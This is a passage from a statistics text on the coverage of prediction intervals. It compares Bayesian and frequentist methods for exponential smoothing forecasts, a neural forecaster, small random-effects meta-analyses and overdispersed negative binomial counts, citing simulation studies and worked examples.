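Many businesses forecast with exponential smoothing, which revises an estimated level, trend and seasonal pattern by fractions of each new forecast error. These fractions are called smoothing parameters. In the state space version, a single shock each month affects sales directly and also changes the level, trend and seasonal pattern. In the Monash University working paper *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997) tested whether Bayesian simulation improves the prediction intervals for such a model.

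Their method draws σ² from an inverted gamma distribution. It draws the smoothing parameters from a normal distribution around their maximum likelihood estimates and sets any negative draws to zero. It then simulates future sales from each draw and discards the values farthest from the point forecast until the share left equals the nominal coverage. It holds the initial level, trend and seasonal pattern fixed at their estimates, unlike a full Bayesian analysis.

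They generated quarterly series of 16, 36 or 72 observations and monthly series of 36 or 72, with and without seasonality, at two noise levels and three settings of the smoothing parameters. This made 60 scenarios, with ten series in each, and forecasts of up to two years. They reported coverage divided by the nominal level, so that 100% is ideal. The following figures are averages over the scenarios, horizons and nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99%:

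| Series | Observations | Plug-in | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 | 68% | 89% |
| Quarterly | 36 | 83% | 91% |
| Quarterly | 72 | 92% | 95% |
| Monthly | 36 | 76% | 96% |
| Monthly | 72 | 90% | 95% |

At the 95% level, plug-in intervals had actual coverage of about 76% for quarterly series and 78% for monthly ones, against 86% and 90% for Bayesian simulation. Plug-in coverage was much worse than in the AR(1) simulations, partly because some series were shorter and the model has more to estimate. Snyder and colleagues preferred to judge the methods by medians, which for Bayesian simulation were 97% for quarterly data and 101% for monthly data. But coverage is by definition an average, and the median does not reflect how badly the worst intervals did.

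They also tested a linear approximation, a formula that allows for error in the smoothing parameters but not in σ. Its coverage averaged 89% for quarterly and 88% for monthly data, against 91% and 95% for Bayesian simulation, so most of the improvement for quarterly series came from allowing for error in the smoothing parameters. Neither this study nor Helske and Nyblom's included the parametric bootstrap, the natural frequentist alternative. Their results are good evidence for accounting for estimation error, but not for preferring a Bayesian method of doing so over a frequentist one.

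### Real series

All these simulations used the correct model. Intervals did much worse on real series in the M-competition, a forecasting contest whose results Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (1987) examines the contest's 1,001 series. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical rate on the data used to fit the models, but much higher in forecasting for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

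In *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, Gardner (1988) fitted exponential smoothing models to the same 1,001 series. He measured the models' errors at each horizon within the fitting period and built intervals by assuming that future errors would be normal with the same variance. His 95% intervals contained 78.2% of later outcomes, and his 90% intervals contained 72.7%. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell from 86.2% one step ahead to 71.8% at six steps, and was 74.4% at eighteen.

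Estimation error can't explain all of this, because it should shrink as series get longer. In a subset of 111 series, coverage of the 95% intervals was 57.3% with fewer than 20 observations in the fitting period, 80.0% with 20 to 29, and still only 79.8% with more than 60. The groups differed in more than length, since the longer series were mostly monthly and had longer forecast horizons. But Gardner points to non-normal errors and to the many series that changed direction after the forecasts were made, causes that more data would not remove.

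If forecast errors were normal, coverage of 78.2% would mean their standard deviation was about 1.6 times the value used to compute the intervals. The Bayesian correction for ten-year growth forecasts was only 8% to 15% of the width, so a posterior predictive interval from the same kind of model would probably also have missed far too often.

Gardner's remedy uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/k² of any distribution with finite variance lies more than k standard deviations from its mean. For a 95% interval, k is 4.47, compared with 1.96 under a normal distribution. The Chebyshev intervals contained 96.4% of outcomes but were 2.3 times as wide as the normal ones. Chatfield warns that 95% intervals widened in such ways may have little practical use except to show how uncertain the future is.

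### When opposite errors cancel

Forecasters now also use large neural networks trained on many series, such as TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, compared it with classical methods on 7,200 simulated series, 200 from each of nine processes at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200). TimesFM-3 supplies only the 10th to 90th percentiles, so the widest interval they could test was nominally 80%. The model learns to produce these percentiles in training, without a prior or a sampling theory for the series being forecast.

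Averaged over the nine processes and twelve steps ahead, the classical intervals covered less than 80% with 24 observations and reached or exceeded 80% from 96 observations. TimesFM-3 stayed between 80.2% and 83.4% at every length. Coverage for each process, averaged over the four lengths, varies much more. AutoARIMA and AutoETS in the table are automatic procedures that choose an autoregressive-type model and an exponential smoothing model, respectively:

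| Process | AutoARIMA | AutoETS | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), β₁ = 0.7 | 77.7% | 85.2% | 81.7% |
| Autoregression with moving-average errors | 76.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| Unit root with drift | 70.6% | 61.8% | 70.4% |
| Seasonal autoregression | 75.6% | 66.1% | 84.6% |
| Seasonal exponential smoothing | 72.4% | 68.6% | 81.8% |
| Level with a sudden jump | 98.6% | 98.7% | 85.9% |
| Logistic growth | 83.3% | 76.5% | 84.5% |
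| Intermittent demand | 83.6% | 84.3% | 81.8% |
| AR(1) with changing volatility | 76.0% | 82.5% | 80.7% |
| Average | 79.4% | 79.0% | 81.4% |

AutoARIMA's average coverage is within a point of the nominal level, but it would be 77.0% without the sudden-jump case. In that case, the series jumps by ten times the noise standard deviation during the fitting period. Classical methods treat the jump as ordinary noise, so they overestimate the variance and produce intervals that almost never miss. Those intervals were about twice as wide as TimesFM-3's and had worse interval scores. On the unit-root process, all three methods missed far too often. Excess coverage on a series with a jump raises the average but doesn't help someone forecasting a series with a unit root.

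Averaging the absolute coverage errors prevents overcoverage and undercoverage from cancelling out. Over the 36 combinations of process and length, the average absolute error was 4.7 percentage points for TimesFM-3, 6.6 for AutoARIMA and 10.1 for AutoETS. Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that no method gives reliable 80% intervals on all nine processes.

In the simulations, choosing the model from the data also made point forecasts less accurate. On three non-seasonal processes with 24 observations, AutoARIMA's point forecasts had errors 10% to 14% larger than those of a version given the correct number of lags and differences. AutoARIMA's intervals do not account for the uncertainty in choosing the model.

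On 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 competition, a successor to the M-competition, 80% intervals contained 77.9% of outcomes for AutoARIMA, 78.4% for AutoETS and 76.1% for TimesFM-3. Coverage was much closer to the nominal level than in Gardner's results, but the M4 series were much longer, and 80% intervals depend less on the extreme errors that a normal distribution underestimates. On 101 US macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, coverage was instead too high, at 91.3%, 90.8% and 83.8% respectively. Those forecasts used 20 years of data that included the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, which probably inflated the classical variance estimates much as the simulated jump did. All 101 series also cover the same 18 months, so a calm period in the economy could have raised coverage for most of them.

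## Meta-analysis of few studies, where the prior decides coverage

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies of the same question, such as several trials of one drug. It usually includes far fewer studies than the thirty observations in a short time series. About 75% of 22,453 meta-analyses in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of medical reviews, had five studies or fewer, according to *Implementing informative priors for heterogeneity in meta-analysis using meta-regression and pseudo data* (Rhodes, Turner and colleagues, 2016). With so few studies, the prior can determine whether a Bayesian prediction interval covers too much or too little, and the standard frequentist interval is also unreliable.

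### The random-effects model

Suppose k studies each estimate the effect of a treatment. The random-effects model has two levels:

yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, σᵢ²), θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²).

Here yᵢ is the estimate from study i, and θᵢ is the true effect in that study, the value yᵢ would take with unlimited patients. The within-study variance σᵢ² is the sampling variance of yᵢ, which analysts usually treat as known because each study reports a standard error. The between-study variance τ², also called heterogeneity, measures how much the true effects differ, for example because the studies enrolled different patients or followed them for different periods.

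The prediction interval is for θ_new, the true effect in a new study, drawn from the same N(μ, τ²) distribution as the true effects in the old ones. The estimate from that study would also contain sampling error. Since nobody observes a true effect, researchers check coverage by simulation.

A confidence interval for the average effect μ can mislead when effects vary between studies. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) cites a survey of Cochrane meta-analyses whose 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. In about 70% of these meta-analyses, the 95% prediction interval for the effect in a new study included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

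### The standard frequentist interval

If τ² were known, the difference between θ_new and the estimated mean μ̂ would have variance τ² + SE², where SE is the standard error of μ̂. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, replaced τ² with its estimate and the normal multiplier with one from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom:

μ̂ ± t* √(τ̂² + SE²).

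The t distribution is meant to allow for error in τ̂². Other statisticians had proposed k − 4 or k − 1 degrees of freedom for the confidence interval for μ, and Higgins and colleagues chose k − 2 as a compromise that works with as few as three studies. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues see no convincing theoretical basis for k − 2 in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026).

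Suppose five studies measure effects as log odds ratios, where zero means no effect and positive values favour the treatment. The estimated mean is 0.3, its standard error is 0.12 and τ̂² is 0.04. With 3 degrees of freedom, t* is 3.18, so the half-width is 3.18 × √(0.04 + 0.0144) = 0.74 and the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.44 to 1.04. With the normal multiplier, 1.96, the half-width would be only 0.46. Both prediction intervals include zero, but the usual 95% confidence interval for μ, 0.06 to 0.54, excludes it.

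### Why a few studies say little about τ²

If the five studies are equally precise, these figures imply a within-study variance σ² of 0.032 and a sample variance s² of 0.072 among the five estimates. The sample variance reflects both within-study and between-study variance, so τ̂² is s² − σ² = 0.04. But 4s²/(σ² + τ²) has a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, so the 95% confidence interval for τ² runs from 0 to 0.56. If τ² is 0, every study has the same true effect, whereas if it is 0.56, the middle 95% of true effects extend 1.5 either side of the mean.

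Real data can be even less informative. For seven trials of corticosteroids in patients hospitalized with COVID-19, Kronthaler and Held report a τ² estimate of 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 2.13.

The boundary at τ² = 0 makes this worse. A variance can't be negative, so the estimate of τ² is zero whenever s² is smaller than σ². With five studies like those in the example and a true τ² of 0.04, this happens 22% of the time. The standard interval then shrinks to a half-width of 0.25 and contains the new effect only about 72% of the time.

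Bayesians average over the posterior for τ instead of plugging in a single value, but the data do little to shape that posterior. In the example, the likelihood at τ = 0 is still 42% of its peak. For large τ, it falls only in proportion to 1/τ⁴ with five studies and 1/τ² with three. The prior 1/σ gave exact agreement for a normal sample, but its counterpart here, 1/τ, is unusable. It puts infinite weight near zero, where the likelihood doesn't vanish, so the posterior isn't a probability distribution. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020) notes that when the data add little, the posterior closely resembles the prior.

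### Eleven priors meant to be neutral

Hamaguchi, Noma and colleagues (2019), in *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, tested 11 "noninformative" priors for τ, which are supposed to add as little information as possible. In one set of simulations, they used 7 or 15 studies and varied τ² from 0.01 to 0.20. In the other, they fixed τ² at 0.10 or 0.20 and varied the number of studies from 4 to 20. For each setting, they simulated 10,000 meta-analyses, with studies of unequal precision, and counted how often the 95% interval contained a newly drawn true effect.

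The table gives their coverage results for τ² = 0.10. The second column shows the results of using each prior in the five-study example, where the standard interval has a half-width of 0.74.

| Prior | Half-width in the example | Coverage, 4 or 5 studies | Coverage, more studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shrinkage; uniform in I² | 0.53 | Near 95% | Below 95% |
| DuMouchel | 0.54 | Near 95% | Below 90% |
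| Inverse-gamma (0.001, 0.001) for τ² | 0.61 | Near 95% | Below 95% |
| Conventional (a proper variant of Jeffreys') | 0.62 | Above 95% | Accurate from 12 studies |
| Proportional to 1/√τ | 0.69 | Above 95% | Far below 95% from 7 studies |
| Inverse-gamma (0.01, 0.01) for τ² | 0.72 | Above 95% | Below 95% from 12 studies |
| Jeffreys'; Berger–Deely | 0.77 | Above 95% | Accurate from 12 studies |
| Uniform in τ, unbounded or up to 10 | 0.94 | Above 95% | Accurate from 12 studies |

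The uniform shrinkage prior is flat on a scale very similar to I², the share of the variation between estimates that comes from heterogeneity. Like the prior uniform in I² and DuMouchel's prior, it makes large values of τ improbable. The priors uniform in τ leave the likelihood's long upper tail unchanged. With the same five studies, one supposedly neutral prior produces an interval almost 80% wider than another.

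The priors that did well with four or five studies did so because of the τ² chosen. At τ² = 0.20, the same priors under-covered at every number of studies. With 7 or 15 studies, most of the Bayesian intervals over-covered at τ² = 0.01, and coverage under several priors fell from above 95% to below it as τ² rose. Hamaguchi and colleagues could recommend no prior for accurate coverage with fewer than 10 studies. In the second set of simulations, the uniform, Jeffreys' and Berger–Deely priors had generally accurate coverage from 11 or 12 studies, but with fewer studies their intervals were often too wide to be useful. In a real meta-analysis of three trials of chest-compression-only resuscitation, the uniform priors gave intervals several times as wide as the narrowest.

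The two inverse-gamma priors differ only in whether their parameters are set to 0.01 or 0.001, yet with 6 to 11 studies one covered too little at τ² = 0.10 and the other too much. Each prior is almost flat in the logarithm of τ² down to roughly the value of its parameters, and drops quickly below that. Lowering the parameters from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore gives more prior weight to values of τ² between 0.001 and 0.01. The likelihood is nearly flat there, so the posterior shifts towards τ² = 0. Even smaller parameters would shift it further, so reducing them does not lead to a neutral prior. Rhodes and colleagues show that an inverse-gamma prior is equivalent to adding artificial studies to the data, twice as many as the value of its shape parameter. By that measure the two priors add only 0.002 and 0.02 of a study, which would not lead one to expect the difference in coverage.

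With either 7 or 15 studies, the standard frequentist interval had coverage of about 95% at τ² = 0.01 and lower coverage at every larger τ². At τ² = 0.10, it was among the most accurate methods with 4 or 5 studies but under-covered with more.

The prior can change the conclusion even with more studies. In a meta-analysis of 22 trials of antidepressants for fibromyalgia pain, the intervals included zero under six of the priors but not under the other five. A reviewer could therefore report either that the drugs might have no effect in some populations or that they probably help everywhere, depending on which prior they chose as neutral.

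### Frequentist repairs

Partlett and Riley (2016), in *Random effects meta-analysis*, examined the standard interval and several adjusted versions in 10,000 simulated meta-analyses per setting. For the standard interval with equally precise studies, coverage was as follows:

| τ² relative to σ² | 3 studies | 5 studies | 7 studies | 10 studies | 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
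| 1 | 100% | 92.8% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 93.9% | 91.5% |

Coverage gets worse between three and ten studies because the multiplier t* shrinks faster than the share of meta-analyses in which the estimate of τ² is zero. When τ² equals σ², that share is 39% with three studies, 26% with five and 12% with ten, while t* falls from 12.7 to 3.2 to 2.3. When the estimate is zero, the interval still contains the new effect nearly every time with three studies, because t* is so large, but only 77% of the time with five and about half the time with ten.

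The adjusted versions mostly change the standard error of μ̂, and one also changes the degrees of freedom. They all still plug in a single estimate of τ², and with ten equal studies and τ² equal to σ² their coverage was between 86.9% and 88.7%. One of them, the Kenward–Roger version, can also produce intervals that are far too wide. Partlett and Riley applied it to baseline differences in blood pressure between the groups in seven trials and got a prediction interval of −40.8 to 40.9 mmHg, while every other method gave roughly −0.9 to 1.0.

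Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, stopped plugging in τ̂² and drew τ² from a confidence distribution. This looks like a posterior but needs no prior. Its 95th percentile is a 95% upper confidence limit, and the same holds at other levels. They built it from Cochran's Q, a weighted sum of the squared distances between the estimates and their mean. For each candidate τ², they computed the probability that Q would exceed its observed value. This probability rises with τ² and serves as the cumulative distribution. The interval then takes three steps:

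1. Draw a value of τ² from the confidence distribution, setting it to zero if it would be negative, and recompute the weighted mean of the studies with that value.
2. Add a normal deviation with standard deviation τ for the new study, and a t-distributed error for the uncertainty in the mean.
3. Repeat thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

In their simulations, which included meta-analyses of only three studies, coverage was close to 95%. Mátrai and colleagues independently confirmed this. With seven studies and substantial heterogeneity, they found that this bootstrap method had average coverage of about 94%, compared with 80% to 90% for the other methods.

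Kronthaler and Held also draw τ² but estimate the mean differently. They use Edgington's method, which adds up the studies' one-sided p-values for each candidate μ and compares the total with its distribution if that μ were correct. The resulting interval can be lopsided when the study estimates are. They simulated 4,000 meta-analyses per setting, each with 3 to 50 studies and 10,000 new effects. Coverage was usually close to 95% with more than three studies, similar to the bootstrap's. A version that ignored uncertainty in τ² often had coverage below 80% with three studies, and came close to 95% only with 50 studies and high heterogeneity. The improvement therefore comes mainly from accounting for that uncertainty. *Likelihood-based random-effects meta-analysis with few studies* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about confidence intervals for the mean, where accounting for uncertainty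 in τ² matters more than the choice of estimator.

*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, August 2026) presents the latest method. The method draws τ² as the bootstrap does, then μ from a normal distribution given that τ², and then the new effect. In simulations with 4 to 20 studies, its coverage was generally equal to or higher than the bootstrap's, sometimes slightly above 95% when heterogeneity was low, and its intervals were slightly wider. In six trials of drugs to prevent stroke, where the standard estimate of τ² was zero, the standard interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.24 to 0.59. The new interval ran from 0.20 to 0.77, about 50% wider on the log scale.

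With equally precise studies, Noma and Schwarzer's method differs from a Bayesian analysis under Jeffreys' prior only in how it treats draws that would make τ² negative. In the five-study example, both methods draw σ² + τ² as 4s² divided by a chi-squared variable with 4 degrees of freedom, and about 6% of these draws fall below σ², which would make τ² negative. Noma and Schwarzer set τ² to zero in those cases, which gives a half-width of 0.75. The Bayesian posterior excludes them and rescales the rest, which gives 0.77. If s² had equalled σ², 41% of the draws would have fallen below σ², and the two intervals would have differed much more. This difference probably explains much of the excess coverage that Hamaguchi and colleagues found under Jeffreys' prior when there were few studies or little heterogeneity.

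### What average coverage hides

For the shop manager with 25 months of records, the chance that her interval contained next month's sales depended only slightly on her data. In a small meta-analysis, the chance that an interval contains a new study's true effect can vary greatly with the data. Mátrai and colleagues measured this chance by computing the share of the true-effect distribution that each simulated interval contained.

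With five studies and high heterogeneity, about 60% of the bootstrap's "95%" intervals contained more than 99% of the distribution. A small number contained only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. Very few intervals contained close to 95%. Coverage became roughly symmetric around 95% only with many studies, such as 100. The standard interval had a similar problem, and with 30 studies and low heterogeneity, some of its intervals formed a separate cluster at about 40% coverage because τ² was estimated as zero.

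Even when a method for 95% prediction intervals has perfect average coverage, most individual intervals contain either more or less than 95% of true effects. Reviewers nonetheless often describe a published interval as the range that contains 95% of them. Mátrai and colleagues call for methods that meet a stricter standard than average coverage. They tested only frequentist methods, but a Bayesian interval from five studies relies on the same scant information about τ², so the share of true effects it contains must also vary a good deal.

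### Priors from past meta-analyses

A Bayesian can reply that Hamaguchi and colleagues tested the method without its main advantage, a prior based on earlier research. Five studies are too few to estimate τ² well, but thousands of earlier meta-analyses show how much effects usually vary, and a prior can include that knowledge. Turner, Jackson and colleagues derived such priors from 14,886 Cochrane meta-analyses with binary outcomes, such as death or recovery (*Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity*, 2014). Rhodes, Turner and Higgins used 6,492 with continuous outcomes (*Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*, 2015). Hamaguchi and colleagues don't object to a purely subjective analysis, but they point out that most Bayesian meta-analyses use noninformative priors and that analysts often treat the results as if they were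 frequentist.

Simulations offer some support for this reply, although they tested credible intervals for the mean effect, not prediction intervals. In *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) tested half-normal priors (the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero) and recommended a scale of 0.5 or 1 for log odds ratios. Coverage was above the nominal level in a range of settings, and the intervals tended to be shorter than those from the Knapp–Hartung method, a frequentist alternative that was also conservative. But *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse-event meta-analysis* (2020) found that a half-normal prior with scale 1 led to coverage far below 95% when the true τ was 1 and the meta-analysis included only a few small trials with rare events.

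The five-study example allows a direct check on prediction intervals. With a half-normal prior, the half-width is 0.70 at scale 0.5 and 0.83 at scale 1, compared with 0.94 under a uniform prior. For scale 0.5, repeated samples of five such studies give these coverage rates:

| True τ | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99% |
| 0.2 | About 98% |
| 0.5 | About 93% |
| 1 | About 88% |

Coverage averaged over the prior is 95%, as it must be for any proper prior. That average is useful here, as it was for the retail chain with hundreds of shops, because we can estimate the distribution of τ from thousands of actual meta-analyses.

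A reviewer whose topic has unusually variable effects still gets lower coverage, and five studies are too few to show that the topic is unusual. A more specific prior reduces this risk. Rhodes and colleagues derived inverse-gamma priors from 3,873 meta-analyses, which they classified by medical speciality, treatments compared and type of outcome, with separate groups for deaths from any cause and for subjective outcomes such as pain.

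## Overdispersed counts in small samples

Five studies are too few to estimate how much effects vary, and with some kinds of count data, twenty observations are also too few. Suppose the shop stocks a spare part that sells one unit a month on average, but usually sells none and occasionally sells a dozen. Such counts are overdispersed, meaning that their variance exceeds their mean. The Poisson distribution, the simplest model for counts, has a variance equal to its mean, so under it the busy months would be almost impossible.

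### The negative binomial model

The negative binomial distribution allows for overdispersion by giving each month its own sales rate. The rates follow a gamma distribution with mean μ and shape θ, and sales in a month are Poisson at that month's rate. The variance of sales is the Poisson part, μ, plus the variance of the rates:

Var(Y) = μ + μ²/θ.

A small θ means strong overdispersion. As θ grows, the second term vanishes and the model approaches the Poisson. Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, notes that the two models are indistinguishable in practice at θ = 1000. He was interested in epidemics such as SARS, where most patients infect nobody and a few infect many.

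With μ = 1 and θ = 0.1, the variance is 11. Sales are zero in 79% of months and reach 10 or more in only 2.8%, but those months account for 47% of all units sold. A record of 20 months has a 57% chance of containing none of them. The average of such a record is usually below the true mean, and the record doesn't show how long the upper tail is. Across all 20-month records, 30% have an average of half the true mean or less.

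Estimates of θ have a similar problem. Lloyd-Smith found that maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the data most probable, tends to overestimate θ in small samples and so to underestimate overdispersion. The bias shrank as samples grew.

### The 2026 comparison

In *Bayesian credible and prediction intervals for the two-parameter negative binomial (NB2) model* (August 2026), Hasan, Murshed and Hasan compared a Bayesian method with three frequentist ones. They simulated samples of 20, 50, 100 or 200 counts, with μ at 1, 3, 5 or 10 and θ at 0.1, 1, 4 or 10. From each sample they calculated 95% intervals for μ, for one future count, and for the mean of m future counts, with m at 5, 10, 20 or 30.

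Their main prior makes log μ normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and log θ normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5. Under this prior, μ has a 95% probability of being between 0.02 and 50, and θ has a 95% probability of being between 0.007 and 134. They ran the Bayesian method on 2,000 samples per setting, so its coverage figures have a standard error of about half a percentage point.

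The simplest alternative is the Wald interval, ȳ ± 1.96 s √(1/n + 1/m), where ȳ and s are the sample mean and standard deviation. The likelihood-based interval replaces s² with ȳ + ȳ²/θ̂, where θ̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate. Both intervals assume normal errors. The third alternative is the simpler form of the parametric bootstrap, which pools the predictions of the refitted models without Beran's calibration.

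Hasan and colleagues count a failed computation as a miss, which can lower a method's measured coverage considerably. *Improved estimation in negative binomial regression* (Kenne Pagui, Salvan and Sartori, 2022) reports simulations of 10,000 samples, each with 20 counts and both μ and θ equal to 2. In 535 of them, the sample variance was below the mean, in which case no maximum likelihood estimate exists. The search for the estimate failed in another 163. A method that failed on all 698 samples and had 95% coverage on the rest would have 88.4% coverage under Hasan and colleagues' rule. Kenne Pagui and colleagues instead compared methods only on samples where all of them worked, which leaves out some of the hardest samples.

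Counting failures as misses makes sense for a manager who needs an interval every month. But a failure is visible, unlike a miss, and the average widths still include only successful computations. Hasan and colleagues define coverage both with and without failures, but their simulation tables report only the version with failures and omit the frequentist failure rates. The Bayesian computation never failed in 128,000 fits, though 242 fits that triggered a convergence warning were counted as successes.

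### Why the target changes the verdict

The Bayesian method's advantage depends heavily on what it is predicting. With 20 counts, μ = 1 and θ = 0.1, coverage was as follows, with average width in brackets:

| Target | Bayesian | Wald | Likelihood-based | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One future count | 95.5% (12.81) | 94.2% (6.78) | 93.0% (7.20) | 92.8% (7.15) |
| Mean of 5 | 95.1% (10.26) | 87.9% (3.68) | 84.8% (3.89) | 83.7% (5.06) |
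| Mean of 10 | 95.2% (9.32) | 84.2% (3.05) | 79.3% (3.18) | 78.5% (4.18) |
| Mean of 30 | 93.6% (8.26) | 79.4% (2.50) | 74.7% (2.56) | 75.7% (3.24) |

For one future count, the Bayesian interval is nearly twice as wide as the others and has only slightly higher coverage. Because most counts are zero, almost any interval that starts at zero has high coverage. The range from 0 to 6 contains 95.4% of counts, and extending it to 13 adds only three percentage points.

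Error in estimating μ matters much more when predicting the mean of 30 counts than when predicting a single count. The error in predicting a mean of m counts from the average of 20 has variance 11/m + 11/20. The second term, which comes from estimating μ, is 5% of the total for one count but 60% for the mean of 30. When the estimate is too low, the interval also tends to be too narrow, because a record without busy months has both a low average and a small standard deviation. Suppose the 20 months consist of 17 with no sales, two with one sale and one with three. The Wald interval for average monthly sales over the next 30 months then runs from 0 to 0.67 and has only a 35% chance of containing the outcome. About 13% of 20-month records have five or fewer sales, as this one does.

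Most of the Bayesian interval's extra width is needed for 95% coverage. Suppose the manager knew that θ was 0.1 but did not know μ. Given total sales over all 50 months, the distribution of the last 30 months' share doesn't depend on μ. She can therefore rule out future totals that would make that share improbable, much as Hoff does for normal data, and get coverage of at least 95% at every μ. The average width of such an interval is between 6 and 7 if it starts at zero and nearly 10 if it allows 2.5% in each tail. The Bayesian interval, which is computed without the value of θ, has an average width of 8.26.

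The interval score is less favourable to the Bayesian method. The Wald interval is 5.76 units narrower but misses 20.6% of the time, and each miss adds 40 points per unit of distance outside the interval. Even if the Bayesian interval's own misses added nothing to its score, the Wald misses would have to fall about 0.7 units outside the interval on average to offset the difference in width. A rough calculation from the model puts that average distance at about 0.7, so the two scores are probably close.

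The methods also converge when overdispersion is mild or samples are large. With 20 counts and θ = 10, coverage for the mean of 30 was 97.2% for the Bayesian interval and 94.1% for the Wald interval, and the Bayesian interval was 12% wider. With 200 counts and θ = 0.1, coverage was 95.9% for the Bayesian interval and 93.5% for the Wald interval.

### Three priors that look alike

All these results use μ = 1, which is also the median of the prior for μ. Hasan and colleagues tested two other families of prior, a gamma distribution and a Student's t distribution for the logarithm of each parameter. They matched both to the main prior, so that all three have the same median and nearly the same 97.5th percentile. The table gives coverage and width for the mean of 10 future counts, again with 20 observations and θ = 0.1:

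| Prior | μ = 1 | μ = 5 | μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal (main) | 95.6% (9.36) | 93.2% (30.20) | 93.5% (58.45) |
| Gamma | 95.7% (16.39) | 95.9% (40.04) | 95.8% (65.44) |
| Log-Student-t | 94.6% (6.75) | 90.7% (24.30) | 91.2% (53.29) |

At μ = 1, the gamma prior gives intervals 2.4 times as wide as the log-Student-t prior does, with almost the same coverage. The gamma prior puts much more probability on values of θ very close to zero, where the upper tail is extremely long, and 20 counts are too few to rule those values out. The log-Student-t prior has heavier extreme tails but is more concentrated around 1. Its intervals are short and have good coverage when μ is 1, but their coverage drops by three to four points when μ is 5 or 10.

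A prior meant to be only weakly informative can have a large effect when there are few counts, as it can in small meta-analyses. With more counts, the effect nearly disappears. With 100 counts, μ = 1 and θ = 1, the average interval widths under the three priors were 1.83 or 1.84.

### When the counts are not negative binomial

Hasan and colleagues also fitted the negative binomial model to counts from other distributions. In the Poisson-lognormal model, monthly rates follow a lognormal distribution instead of a gamma, with the same mean and variance. Coverage for the mean of 30 future counts was:

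| Sample size and θ | μ | Bayesian | Wald |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 20, θ = 0.1 | 1 | 88.0% | 81.3% |
| n = 20, θ = 0.1 | 5 | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| n = 20, θ = 0.1 | 10 | 78.9% | 78.7% |
| n = 100, θ = 1 | 1 | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| n = 100, θ = 1 | 5 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| n = 100, θ = 1 | 10 | 89.6% | 93.9% |

The Bayesian lead disappears at higher means, and with 100 counts the Wald interval does better. The Wald interval uses the sample variance, which approaches the true variance whatever the distribution. The Bayesian method calculates the variance from θ, and the value of θ that best fits the common, smaller counts can imply the wrong variance. With 100 counts, μ = 10 and θ = 1, a 95% interval for μ should be about 4.11 wide. The Bayesian intervals averaged 3.52 and the Wald intervals 4.01.

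Misspecification can also make the Bayesian interval too wide. Another test changed a random 20% of counts to zero. A negative binomial model can account for the extra zeros only with a smaller θ, which also lengthens the upper tail. With 200 counts, μ = 10 and θ = 10, the Bayesian interval for one future count had 100% coverage and an average width of 36, compared with 98% and 24 for the Wald interval. With 20 counts, μ = 1 and θ = 0.1, the extra zeros had little effect on the Bayesian interval's coverage, which was 93.5% for the mean of 30 future counts, compared with 76.9% for the Wald interval.

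### A fault in two of the rivals

In large samples from a negative binomial distribution, the likelihood-based interval for μ should be almost identical to the Wald interval, because both are centred on the sample mean and use estimates of the same variance. With 200 counts, μ = 1 and θ = 1, the variance is 2 and the correct width is 2 × 1.96 × √(2/200) = 0.39. The Wald interval averaged 0.39 and the Bayesian interval 0.40, but the likelihood-based interval averaged only 0.32. That width corresponds to a variance of 1.33 and an estimated θ of about 3. Maximum likelihood estimates approach the true value as samples grow, so an error this large with 200 counts is suspicious.

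Results for other values of μ, in the study's appendix, suggest what went wrong. The table compares the likelihood-based interval for μ, with 200 counts, to the interval that a Poisson model would give:

| μ | θ | Correct width | Poisson width | Reported width | Coverage at Poisson width | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 83% | 89.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 67% | 68.8% |
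| 5 | 1 | 1.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 58% | 56.8% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 71% | 70.6% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.91 | 0.88 | 2.81 | 45% | 92.1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8.81 | 0.88 | 8.79 | 16% | 92.3% |

In the third and fourth rows, the reported widths equal the Poisson widths to two decimal places, and the coverage matches what those widths would produce, so these intervals include almost no adjustment for overdispersion. In the first row, the width lies between the Poisson and correct values, as would happen if the fitted model accounted for overdispersion in only some samples. The bootstrap intervals have nearly the same widths and coverage because they start from the same fitted model.

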